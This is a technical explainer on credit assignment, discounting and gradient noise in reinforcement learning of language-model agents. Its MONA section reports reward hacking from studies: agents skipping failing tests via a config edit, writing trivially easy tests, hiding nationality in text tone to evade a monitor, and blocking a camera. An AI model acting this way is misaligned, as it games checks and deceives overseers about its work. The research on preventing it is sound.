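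The critic also reduces noise only modestly. Suppose one logit controls which file the agent edits after reading the test. Among these attempts, the true slope of expected reward with respect to that logit is 0.1. With a constant baseline of 0.25, the variance of a one-attempt estimate is 0.056. Using the exact critic at λ = 1 lowers it to 0.050, about a tenth less. At λ = 0 the variance is zero, because the right edit always gets +0.20 and the wrong one always gets −0.20. At λ = 1, most of the noise comes from what happens after the edit, and a prediction made before the edit cannot remove it.

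### What a wrong critic does

The case for λ = 0 depends on the critic being accurate. Suppose again that it predicts 0.5 after the wrong edit instead of 0.2. At λ = 0, the wrong edit gets an advantage of 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 whether the agent passes or fails, regardless of batch size.

At λ = 1, the edit's advantage doesn't change. It is still +0.6 after a pass and −0.4 after a failure, because the prediction that follows the edit has cancelled out. In between, the critic's error of 0.3 enters in proportion to 1 − λ:

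| λ | Average advantage of the right edit | Average advantage of the wrong edit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | +0.20 | −0.185 | 0.385 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.10 |

The gap trains the choice of file. At λ = 0 it is a quarter of its true size, so the agent still learns to prefer the right file, but four times more slowly at the same learning rate. If the critic predicted 0.7 after the wrong edit, that edit would get +0.3 and the right one +0.2, so training would teach the agent to edit the wrong file.

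The result at λ = 0.95 is mild in the table only because a single action separates the edit from the reward. If each token is an action, thousands of actions may separate them, and almost none of the correction from the final reward reaches the edit.

At λ = 1, the wrong prediction still changes the weights on whatever the agent does after the edit, from +0.8 to +0.5 in a pass and from −0.2 to −0.5 in a failure. The average weight falls from 0 to −0.3, but this shift cancels out in the expected gradient, as with any other baseline. The wrong prediction does add noise, as the mean squared weight at that point rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

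Venkatraman and colleagues state the general condition for this. The critic may use any information that, given the history so far, is independent of the token it helps to weight. It can therefore use a reference solution that the agent never sees, but not later tokens, test results or rewards from the same attempt.

The order of the updates matters for the same reason. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before they train the critic on the new batch. If they trained the critic first and it memorized the outcome of each attempt, it would predict R at every point, and R − V would be zero everywhere. Setting λ to one does not prevent this bias, because the critic's prediction would still depend on the outcome of the action it helps to weight.

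### A constant in place of the critic

Suppose the critic predicts the same number b at every point until the attempt ends. Every TD error except the last is then zero, and the last is R − b. With γ and λ at one, each token gets

$$\hat A_t = R - b$$

If b is a group baseline, this estimator is the one used in RLOO or Dr. GRPO, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives GRPO's. Venkatraman and colleagues describe RLOO's baseline as a value function that needs no training and uses only the rewards of the other attempts.

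So group methods and a critic with gamma and lambda both at one differ only in the baseline. Before the first token, an exact critic predicts the average reward for the task, which RLOO's baseline also estimates. Later in the attempt, the critic's baseline changes with the reward the agent can expect from that point, while the group's baseline stays the same.

This equivalence fails when λ is below one. If the critic predicts a constant b, the token at step t gets a weight of λ^(T−t)(R − b), which shrinks toward the start of the attempt. At λ = 0, only the last token gets any weight. A critic that cannot yet tell promising states from poor ones would therefore give early decisions little useful signal unless λ is at or very near one.

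*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared two baselines for training chatbots and summarizers with rewards from a learned model of human preferences. One was a trained critic, used with λ = 1. The other was a moving average of past rewards, subtracted from the reward for the whole response. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with reference responses.

| Task and model | Win rate with a learned critic | Win rate with a moving average |
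|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| Dialogue, Pythia | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Dialogue, Llama | 52.3% | 55.3% |

The critic did not help in these tests. The comparison does not fully isolate its effect, because the versions also count a penalty for drifting from the original model differently. The responses were also short. On Llama dialogue, they averaged 39 tokens with the critic and 47 with the moving average, which leaves little room for the expected reward to change during a response.

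### How both parameters came to be one

The two settings have different histories. Language-model training was already undiscounted in 2019, but it continued to bootstrap for several years.

Schulman and colleagues developed GAE for simulated robots and already defined the goal as the total undiscounted reward. They used γ only to reduce noise, and accepted some bias in return. A walking biped did best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. By their rule of thumb, γ = 0.995 discounts away effects that arrive much more than 200 steps after an action, or two seconds of simulated time. The walking robots still got plenty of feedback within that window because they received a reward for forward speed at every step. By the same rule, an agent rewarded only at the end would get almost no feedback on actions taken much more than 200 steps earlier.

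*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. It set γ to 1 and, apart from the settings it lists, kept the PPO defaults of an existing implementation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, so its training was undiscounted but still bootstrapped.

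Bootstrapping was a more reasonable choice there than it would be for a long agent attempt. The summaries were meant to stay under 48 tokens. At that length, the final reward's coefficient in the first token's advantage is 0.95^47, or about 9%, and the critic's predictions account for the other 91%. Stiennon and colleagues also initialized the critic from their trained reward model, so its early predictions already reflected summary quality to some degree.

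Other early work on human preferences also used short texts. The continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks were 24 tokens long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that human-written example answers averaged 38 tokens for prompts from contractors and 88 for prompts from customers. Yang and colleagues credit InstructGPT with bringing PPO to language models at scale.

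Ahmadian and colleagues then questioned whether to bootstrap at all. They kept γ at 1, compared four values of λ, and found that λ = 1 earned the most reward. They argue that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradients are less noisy than those of a robot policy trained from scratch, and reducing the noise further isn't worth the bias. This is plausible for one short response, but a coding agent also receives sixty tool outputs, which can make otherwise similar attempts diverge.

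Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, applied both settings, γ = 1 and λ = 1, to verifiable rewards. They used PPO to train models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and reasoning problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They reported that training was more stable with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.95, and remarked that practitioners in traditional reinforcement learning usually consider γ = 1 and λ = 1 suboptimal.

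Hu and colleagues' method also comes close to the pure formula R − V. Earlier preference training penalized the model for drifting from the original, which Ahmadian and colleagues describe as a small positive or negative reward at each token. Hu and colleagues dropped that penalty, leaving only the final reward. They still normalized the advantages across each batch, which rescaled them.

Hu and colleagues started their critic from a base language model with a randomly initialized output layer, while Stiennon and colleagues started theirs from a reward model. This may partly explain why 0.95 was workable for short summaries but did poorly for long reasoning, though neither experiment separates the effect of the critic's starting point from that of text length.

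Recent papers treat γ = 1 as standard but justify it differently. Yang and colleagues say it is common because the episodes are finite. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, similarly pair undiscounted returns with a fixed number of steps and discounted returns with an infinite horizon. But a finite episode only guarantees that the undiscounted sum is finite, and a developer could still discount the rewards. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, prefer γ = 1 so that long responses do not lose reward merely for being long.

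Schulman and colleagues' definition of the goal justifies omitting the discount more directly. If a developer wants the agent to pass as many tests as possible, the goal is to maximize undiscounted reward, so the developer needs a reason to use any discount.

No such argument exists for λ = 1, because λ does not change the goal. The choice of λ depends on how accurate the critic is and how much noise the developer can tolerate. Group methods don't face this choice because they have no critic to bootstrap from. Their popularity helps explain Yang and colleagues' finding that nearly all methods for language models rely on the full observed return.

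## How does leaving out the discount change what the agent learns to do?

A discount is optional when every attempt ends, and adding one makes a late success worth less than an early one. This teaches the agent to work efficiently on some tasks and to skip necessary steps on others.

With a single reward R at the end of T actions, the return at action t is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$$

The share of the reward that reaches the first action depends on γ and on what counts as one step of delay.

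| One step of delay is | Steps in the attempt | Discount | Share reaching the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turn | 64 | 0.95 | 4% |
| A turn | 64 | 0.99 | 53% |
| Any token in the context | 131,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0002% |
| A token the model wrote | 16,200 | 0.9999 | 20% |

Even a discount of 0.9999, which is milder than 0.95, leaves about two millionths of the reward after 131,000 tokens. If tool outputs count toward the delay, a command that prints a long log also reduces the credit for everything the agent did before it.

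### Why short successes win

An attempt that passes in T turns has a return of γ^(T−1) at the first turn. With γ = 0.95, that return is 0.63 for a pass in 10 turns and 0.14 for a pass in 40 turns. Without a discount, it is 1 for both.

With a discount factor γ below 1, adding a turn delays every later reward by one turn, which reduces the value of those rewards at each earlier turn by a fraction 1 − γ. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, the reduction is 5% per added turn, whether the agent used the turn to repeat a query or to check its work. An extra turn therefore raises the expected discounted reward only if it multiplies the chance of passing by more than 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

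In training, the discount favored shorter attempts even when longer ones also passed. Ma and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several simulated apps, and looked at groups in which every attempt passed. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average turn-level credit in 92% to 94% of these groups, depending on the model's size. When they recomputed the credit for the same attempts without a discount, the figure fell to between 5% and 16%.

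A discount can also reverse the ranking of two strategies. In the coding task, the agent passes 40% of the time after reading the failing test and 10% of the time after guessing. If reading the test makes attempts n turns longer, it has the higher discounted return only while 0.4γⁿ is greater than 0.1. Guessing has the higher return once n reaches 28 with γ = 0.95, or 138 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.95 and n = 28, an agent that fully optimized the discounted objective would guess, finishing 28 turns sooner but passing 10% of the time instead of 40%.

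A discount has no effect on failures that score 0. If failures score −1, it shrinks the penalty for early turns in a long failure, which makes failing slowly look better than failing quickly.

The exact gradient of the discounted objective gives every turn in an attempt the same weight, γ^(T−1)R, because the discounted reward multiplies the log-probability of the whole attempt. Methods that discount turn by turn use γ^(T−t)R instead. Both weightings favor short successes, but turn-by-turn discounting reinforces the last turn with the full reward and earlier turns progressively less.

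### Experiments with and without a discount

One of the clearest cases for a discount comes from the GEM library. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the agent is told whether the number is larger or smaller, so the best strategy is binary search. With lower values of γ, the agent took fewer turns and moved closer to binary search. Liu and colleagues put the optimum at log₂ 50, or about 5.6 turns, though a search that stops at the first correct guess needs 4.9 turns on average and never more than six. Without a discount, counting up from 1 earns as much as binary search, provided the agent finds the number before the turn limit.

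In *PORTool*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found a discount useful. They trained assistants to answer real user queries in at most six steps, using 21 tools such as weather and flight search. Their method scores each step by the outcomes of the attempts that pass through it, and the discount applies to that score. Of the four values they compared, 0.95 gave the highest outcome reward in training and the fewest tool calls. With no discount, the outcome reward became competitive, but the agents tended to make more calls. The discount's clearest benefit was therefore fewer tool calls. The 0.95 discount was mild, since the first step of a six-step attempt still kept 77% of the reward.

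Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, provide weaker evidence about discounting than their scores suggest. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with code in at most three turns. Its average scores on two benchmarks were 45.39% at γ = 0.5, 45.14% at 0.7, 46.86% at 0.9 and 46.18% at 1.0. But the scores at 1.0 are identical to those of a run with neither the discount nor the method's partial credit for failed attempts, while the scores at 0.9 match the full method. The sweep therefore seems to change both the discount and the partial credit. Without partial credit, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.18% to 45.29%.

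Ma and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with three training runs per setting at each of three model sizes. Their method, ProCredit, rewards turns for measurable progress as well as for the final outcome. They also tested GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns taken from the same state. The table gives the share of 168 test tasks that the agents completed.

| Method and discount | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
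|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit, none | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| ProCredit, 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| GiGPO, none | 64.7% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| GiGPO, 0.95 | 64.5% | 69.8% | 57.0% |

ProCredit did better without a discount at all three sizes. The three-point gap at 4B is not much larger than the standard deviation between discounted runs, which was 2.5 points. The gaps at the other two sizes, 10 and 13.5 points, are less likely to be noise, although the discounted runs also varied more at those sizes.

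Discounting made the agents' attempts shorter at every level of difficulty. These are the averages for the 9B model:

| Task difficulty | Turns without discount | Turns at 0.95 | Success without discount | Success at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On hard tasks, agents trained with discounting took seven fewer turns on average and succeeded half as often. Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps these tasks require. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the averages alone whether taking fewer turns caused the failures.

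Some of the damage may come from noise instead. ProCredit subtracts the average return over all turns in a group from each turn's return. If every attempt in a group passes after 33 turns, and we ignore progress rewards, a discount of 0.95 gives the first turn a return of 0.19, while the average is 0.49. Training then makes the opening of every passing attempt less likely and its ending more likely. These changes cancel in expectation, as with any constant baseline, but they would not occur without a discount.

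### What differs between the tasks

The experiments that favor a discount have short attempts, so the discount removes little of the reward. In a three-turn attempt with γ = 0.9, the first turn still receives at least 81% of the reward. On AppWorld's hard tasks, where the undiscounted 4B agents took 34 turns on average, the first turn would receive only about 19% with γ = 0.95.

The tasks also differ in whether extra turns help. In the guessing game, every turn beyond binary search is wasted, so the fastest strategy is also the most reliable. An AppWorld task may need changes in several apps, and an agent that skips a lookup or a final check finishes sooner but fails more often. Software repair is more like AppWorld. Reading a test or rerunning the suite takes a turn but makes success more likely, and a discount of 0.95 penalizes that turn as much as one spent on a pointless command.

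### Blackwell optimality

In theory, a mild enough discount can lead the agent to take fewer turns without succeeding less often. The idea goes back to David Blackwell's 1962 work. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to one.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The difference between two policies' discounted values is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so unless it is zero everywhere, it can change sign only a finite number of times. Because there are also finitely many deterministic policies, their ranking stops changing once γ exceeds some value below one. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every optimal policy for the discounted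 problem is also Blackwell-optimal.

In October 2025, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to language models with a pass-or-fail reward. Let p be a policy's success rate, L the average length of its successful attempts and ε = 1 − γ. Its discounted value is then approximately

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big[1 - \varepsilon(L-1)\big]$$

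As ε shrinks, any difference in success rate p eventually outweighs any difference in length, so length matters only between policies with the same success rate. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts.

It is hard to know how close to one γ has to be. In the coding task, if reading the test adds 30 turns, γ must exceed (0.1/0.4)^(1/30), or about 0.955, for reading to have the higher discounted return. If the quicker strategy passed 39% of the time instead of 10%, and reading added only 10 turns, γ would have to exceed 0.997. Favoring a slower strategy that is only slightly more accurate thus requires a γ very near one, and a single γ used for many tasks must be high enough for the task that requires the highest value.

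The approximation is also of little help for long attempts. Ayoub and colleagues bound its error by ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε², where H is the maximum length and ε = 1 − γ. With H = 16,200 tokens and γ = 0.9999, the bound is about 1.3, which is larger than any possible success rate.

Ayoub and colleagues choose γ by lowering it until training accuracy begins to fall below that of the undiscounted run. They multiply the correctness reward by γ^K, where K counts only reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on grade-school problems by 0.5% to 1%, because the model sometimes dropped required formatting tags or zeros from long numbers.

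| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

The answers became 13% to 37% shorter with little loss of accuracy, partly because Ayoub and colleagues reported only discounts that had matched the undiscounted run in training. In a separate sweep, stronger discounts shortened answers further but could lower accuracy. All the tests used single mathematics answers without tool calls, so they do not show that the same procedure would work for an agent with sixty turns.

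Even a mild discount can have a large effect on GRPO's updates. Suppose four attempts all pass, in 20, 22, 24 and 26 turns, and γ is 0.999. Their rewards lie between 0.975 and 0.981. Dr. GRPO gives the shortest attempt an advantage of about +0.003 and the longest −0.003. GRPO divides these by the standard deviation, which is also tiny, so they become +1.34 and −1.34, about as large as the advantages that separate a pass from a failure. The theorem's guarantee that accuracy comes first applies to the discounted reward, and GRPO's division changes the weight of speed relative to accuracy.

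Ma and colleagues tested the discount as something close to a pure tie-break between successful attempts. One version of ProCredit applied it only to groups in which every attempt passed, so it could not favor a quick failure over a slow success. This did not lower completion at 4B, but lowered it by 4.5 points at 9B and 4.3 at 35B. At 9B, success on medium tasks fell from 78.7% to 71.1%. The theorem describes an optimal policy, but training adjusts one set of parameters shared across all tasks. The agent probably learns to be brief on tasks it already solves and then carries the habit over to harder ones.

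### Published discounts and their substitutes

Some published agent-training methods use a discount instead of the standard γ = 1. GiGPO's default is 0.95, which Ma and colleagues say its developers chose without an ablation. On AppWorld, that default lowered GiGPO's score by 5.5 points at 9B and 17.4 at 35B. Wu and colleagues use 0.95 and Ding and colleagues use 0.9, both with very short attempts. A discount that works in one environment may need to be tested again in another.

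Liu and colleagues note that GRPO doesn't allow turn-by-turn discounting, so earlier projects tuned the maximum number of turns instead. Ayoub and colleagues show that GRPO can still discount by scaling the final reward by γ^K, because this changes only the reward used in the group comparison.

A cap on turns or tokens penalizes only attempts that exceed the limit. Yang and colleagues describe several versions for reasoning models. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit between rounds of training. DAPO's penalty starts at a threshold and grows with the overrun, while LEASH raises its penalty when responses exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter. If the limit is high enough for hard tasks, these methods discourage excessively long attempts without penalizing useful steps. But if the limit is 60 turns, they don't reward the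 agent for finishing in 20 instead of 40.

Another substitute for the discount is a fixed penalty for every turn or token. Ayoub and colleagues argue that a small enough penalty ranks policies by accuracy and then by length, as a mild discount does. The two diverge once the penalty is large relative to the reward. A fixed penalty also applies to failures, so it can teach an agent to give up. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per turn and a hard task takes 60 turns with a 5% chance of success. Trying earns 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55 on average, while quitting after five turns earns −0.05. With a discount and a score of 0 for failure, quitting earns 0 and trying earns a positive amount on average, however long the task takes.

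### Credit for setting up an exploit

Leaving out the discount also gives full credit to early steps that set up a later exploit. Suppose the coding agent edits a configuration file in turn 5 so that the test runner skips the tests its fix would fail, and the attempt passes in turn 60. With γ = 1 and a group baseline, the edit gets the same positive weight as every other step in the attempt. With γ = 0.95 per turn, the edit still gets 6% of the reward. Only γ = 0 gives the edit no credit for the pass, but it also gives none to reading the failing test.

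Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose replacing the missing credit with an overseer's judgment. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return from an undesired strategy and at least two of its steps were necessary together but not sufficient alone. The agent maximizes only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

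where the first term is the immediate reward for an action and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An overseer could approve of reading the failing test because it is likely to help. The configuration edit would earn approval only if the overseer thought it a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues show that, under this objective, an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. Training can also leave the model with any tendency to cheat that it already had.

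The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The test-writing reward checked whether each test was correct but ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. Over ten runs per method, ordinary training taught the agent to write trivially easy tests. That agent earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on held-out tests.

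In the loan setting, an agent rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The correct decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time, so leaking nationality increased the agent's reward. With ordinary training, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalized this, and its average penalties were below 0.002 out of 1. Changing the nationality on an otherwise identical application sharply reduced the agent's performance, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The agent trained with MONA did roughly as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

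In the last setting, Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original project's released data and the best result from a new pilot experiment.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval (pilot) |
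|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The exact approval in the middle column comes from a policy that already behaves as intended, which a developer of a real agent would not have. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added noise to the approval and varied how many future steps the agent optimized over. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but too long a horizon brought the hacking back. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons produced the intended behavior.

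MONA fails if the approval depends on what actually happens later. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a frozen copy of the agent finish each episode and using its result as the approval. The trained agent soon learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summaries. This seriously restricts credit assignment, because many ways of valuing a turn use the outcomes of attempts that pass through it. Those methods can estimate the measured reward accurately and still reinforce the first half of an exploit.

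MONA's drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer does not recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37", which expert Go players first thought was a mistake. They expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and in January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time. MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit in one step, such as code that returns the expected test outputs. They suggest making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. For a coding agent, that could mean judging dozens of turns per attempt.

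Heath's pilot tested whether a trained model could provide the approval, calculated as the predicted probability of intended behavior minus that of hacking. The best version avoided hacking but rarely completed the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so its low success rate may reflect too little training as well as poor approval. The approval model also needs examples of hacking to learn from, whereas Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for cases in which the overseer cannot recognize hacking.

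## How does noise grow with the length of the trajectory?

A long trajectory receives a single reward, just as a short one does, but its update sums more token gradients, each of which adds noise. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of this sum grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. How much this slows learning depends on whether the true gradient also grows.

### The variance bound

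Without a baseline, the REINFORCE estimate from one attempt is

$$\hat g = R\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t, \qquad X_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A reward between 0 and 1 cannot lengthen the sum it multiplies, so Wei and colleagues only need to bound the sum. Its squared length has one squared term per action and a cross term for every pair of actions. The cross terms average to zero. By the time the agent chooses action t, the earlier gradients are already fixed, and X_t averages to zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. This leaves

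$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t} X_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2 \;\le\; CT$$

where C is an upper limit on the average squared length of one action's gradient. The sum behaves like a random walk, which typically ends ten times as far from its start after a hundred times as many steps.

Standard bounds for accumulated rewards grow much faster with the trajectory length T. If the agent can earn up to r_max at every action, the total reward can reach T·r_max. The bound depends on the square of this total, which adds two more factors of T and makes the bound C·r_max²·T³. Going from 5 to 200 steps raises this bound 64,000-fold, compared with 40-fold for the bound with a single reward per trajectory.

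Much of the difference between the linear and cubic bounds comes from the scale of the total reward. A total reward that grows with T can also produce a larger true gradient, and dividing the total by T restores the linear bound. The cubic bound therefore does not mean that per-step rewards make learning harder.

The linear bound assumes a fixed policy, a fixed set of tasks, and the same C at every length. It also holds with a fixed baseline between 0 and 1 for each prompt, but it does not cover GRPO's group baseline, bootstrapped advantages, or losses that divide by a varying attempt length. It is only an upper limit, so the actual variance could grow more slowly.

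### Noise relative to the gradient

The number of attempts an update needs depends on the noise scale, which is the variance of a one-attempt estimate divided by the squared length of its mean:

$$\nu = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}$$

Averaging over B attempts divides the variance by B. If the estimate is unbiased, the cosine between the batch's gradient and the true gradient is then about 1/√(1 + ν/B) on average. A batch as large as the noise scale ν gives a cosine of 0.71, and a batch a tenth that size gives 0.30.

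In the coding task, the logit for choosing between reading and guessing has a noise scale of about 7 with a baseline of 0.25. Suppose the agent also makes two-way wording choices, each with its own logit and no effect on the outcome. Each wording choice adds 0.047 to the variance and nothing to the true gradient, so it raises the noise scale by 8.3. With 100 such choices, the noise scale is about 840.

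In this simple version, the extra noise changes only the wording logits. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its tokens, so noise from the wording also affects the choice to read the test.

The bound on variance implies a bound on the noise scale:

$$\nu \le \frac{CT}{\|g\|^2} - 1$$

The noise scale grows linearly with length only if the true gradient g does not shrink as attempts get longer. Irrelevant tokens leave g unchanged. A habit that helps at every turn, such as reading error messages, can make g larger, because each turn's contribution to the gradient adds up in the shared parameters. But if longer tasks are so hard that the agent almost never passes, g may shrink, and the noise scale can then grow faster than the length.

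### Measurements in control tasks

Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale in two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the policy applies one torque to swing up a pole and balance it. In HalfCheetah, it uses six controls to make a two-dimensional figure run. Each task gave one reward at the end of the trajectory, scaled between 0 and 1. At saved points in training, the researchers estimated the true gradient from about two million trajectories and the noise from 128 batches of 65,536. The table shows results for Dr. GRPO's group baseline.

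| Task | Steps | Noise scale | Squared length of the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 13 | 0.0002 |
| Pendulum | 25 | 447 | 0.0011 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 533 | 0.0060 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 144 | 0.0002 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1,949 | 0.0003 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 4,032 | 0.0004 |

When trajectories grew 40-fold, from 5 to 200 steps, the noise scale rose 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah. Most of the increase came between 5 and 25 steps, where the noise scale rose 34-fold in Pendulum and 14-fold in HalfCheetah. From 25 to 200 steps, it rose only 1.2-fold and 2.1-fold. The Pendulum policies also came from runs with different batch sizes at each length. These results are good evidence that longer trajectories are noisier, but they do not establish how fast the noise grows with length.

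The true gradient grew with length in both tasks, so a vanishing gradient did not cause the increase in noise. C was assumed constant, but its measured value in Pendulum rose from 13 to 42. Factors other than length also affected the noise scale, which was 4 to 11 times as large in HalfCheetah as in Pendulum at equal lengths.

For Pendulum's untrained policy at five steps, the group baseline reduced the noise scale from about 70,000 to 10. Most of the noise came from multiplying random gradients by the average reward, which the baseline subtracts. In the coding task, the baseline reduced the noise scale only from about 10 to 7, because a pass-or-fail reward varies a lot around its average.

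In Wei and colleagues' training runs, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. This fits the same pattern, but they did not measure how the noise scale changes with length in language models.

### How many attempts it takes to judge one edit

The wrong edit has a true advantage of −0.2. With an exact baseline and the final reward, its weight in any one attempt is either +0.6 or −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4, twice the size of the true advantage.

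| Times the agent makes the wrong edit | Standard error of the average weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

After about 100 visits, the signal is therefore five times its standard error. The agent makes the wrong edit in a quarter of its attempts, so those visits take about 400 attempts.

A longer attempt does not increase this standard deviation much, because it cannot exceed 0.5 for a pass-or-fail result. Instead, each decision tends to affect the result less. The variance of the reward is the sum of the average squared advantages of all the choices, plus any variance from randomness in the environment. In the coding task, the variance is 0.1875, of which the choice to read or guess contributes 0.0225, the choice of file 0.02, and everything after the edit 0.145.

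If 62 turns contributed equally to the variance of 0.1875, a typical advantage would be about 0.055. Measuring it to the same relative precision would take about 1,550 visits, which is 25 times the number of turns, so the number of visits needed again grows in proportion to the length of the attempt. Real attempts probably have a few decisive turns and many that hardly matter, which makes the decisive ones easier to learn.

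Long attempts rarely share an exact context, so the model has to average over similar contexts through its shared parameters. The success of this averaging depends on whether the model treats those contexts as similar.

### Bits per attempt

Another way to describe the shortage of feedback is to count bits. If an agent passes 25% of the time, the result of one attempt carries at most

$$-0.25\log_2 0.25 - 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

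A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50% and at most 0.08 bits at 1%. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes written feedback on reasoning steps, uses the more general limit that a reward cannot carry more information about the correct steps than its entropy.

Spread over 16,200 model-written tokens, 0.81 bits is about one twenty-thousandth of a bit per token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how people use such figures to argue that reinforcement learning should only be able to bring out behavior the model already has, because it gets one number per attempt while pretraining computes a loss on every token.

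The limit does restrict how fast an agent can use rewards to answer a question. Suppose the agent knows that one strategy passes 40% of the time and the other 10%, but not which is which. One attempt then provides only 0.09 bits about which strategy is better, because most of the uncertainty in the result comes from luck. Getting one bit takes at least 11 attempts.

But the limit applies only to the reward, and the update also uses the trajectory itself. The trajectory already contains the agent's strategy, so one bit of reward can determine whether to reinforce a debugging strategy that takes thousands of tokens to carry out. If the model can already read tests and guess at fixes, training only has to change how often it does each.

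At a 25% pass rate, 200 updates of 2,048 attempts each provide up to about 330,000 bits in total, which is still small compared with a language model's capacity. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a training library, repeats advice that reinforcement learning can work with small adapters, which have far fewer trainable parameters than the full model, because policy gradients extract roughly one bit per episode.

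Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* points out that training reduces an attempt's tool calls, reasoning and error traces to one score. A method that also learns from those logs can get more than 0.81 bits from an attempt.

### The Optimal Token Baseline

A better baseline can reduce noise without any new evidence. The group mean gives every attempt equal weight. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, argue that attempts with large gradients should count more, because they cause most of the variance. If S is the sum of an attempt's token gradients and B is a baseline, the variance is

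$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-B)^2\,\|S\|^2\big] - \|g\|^2$$

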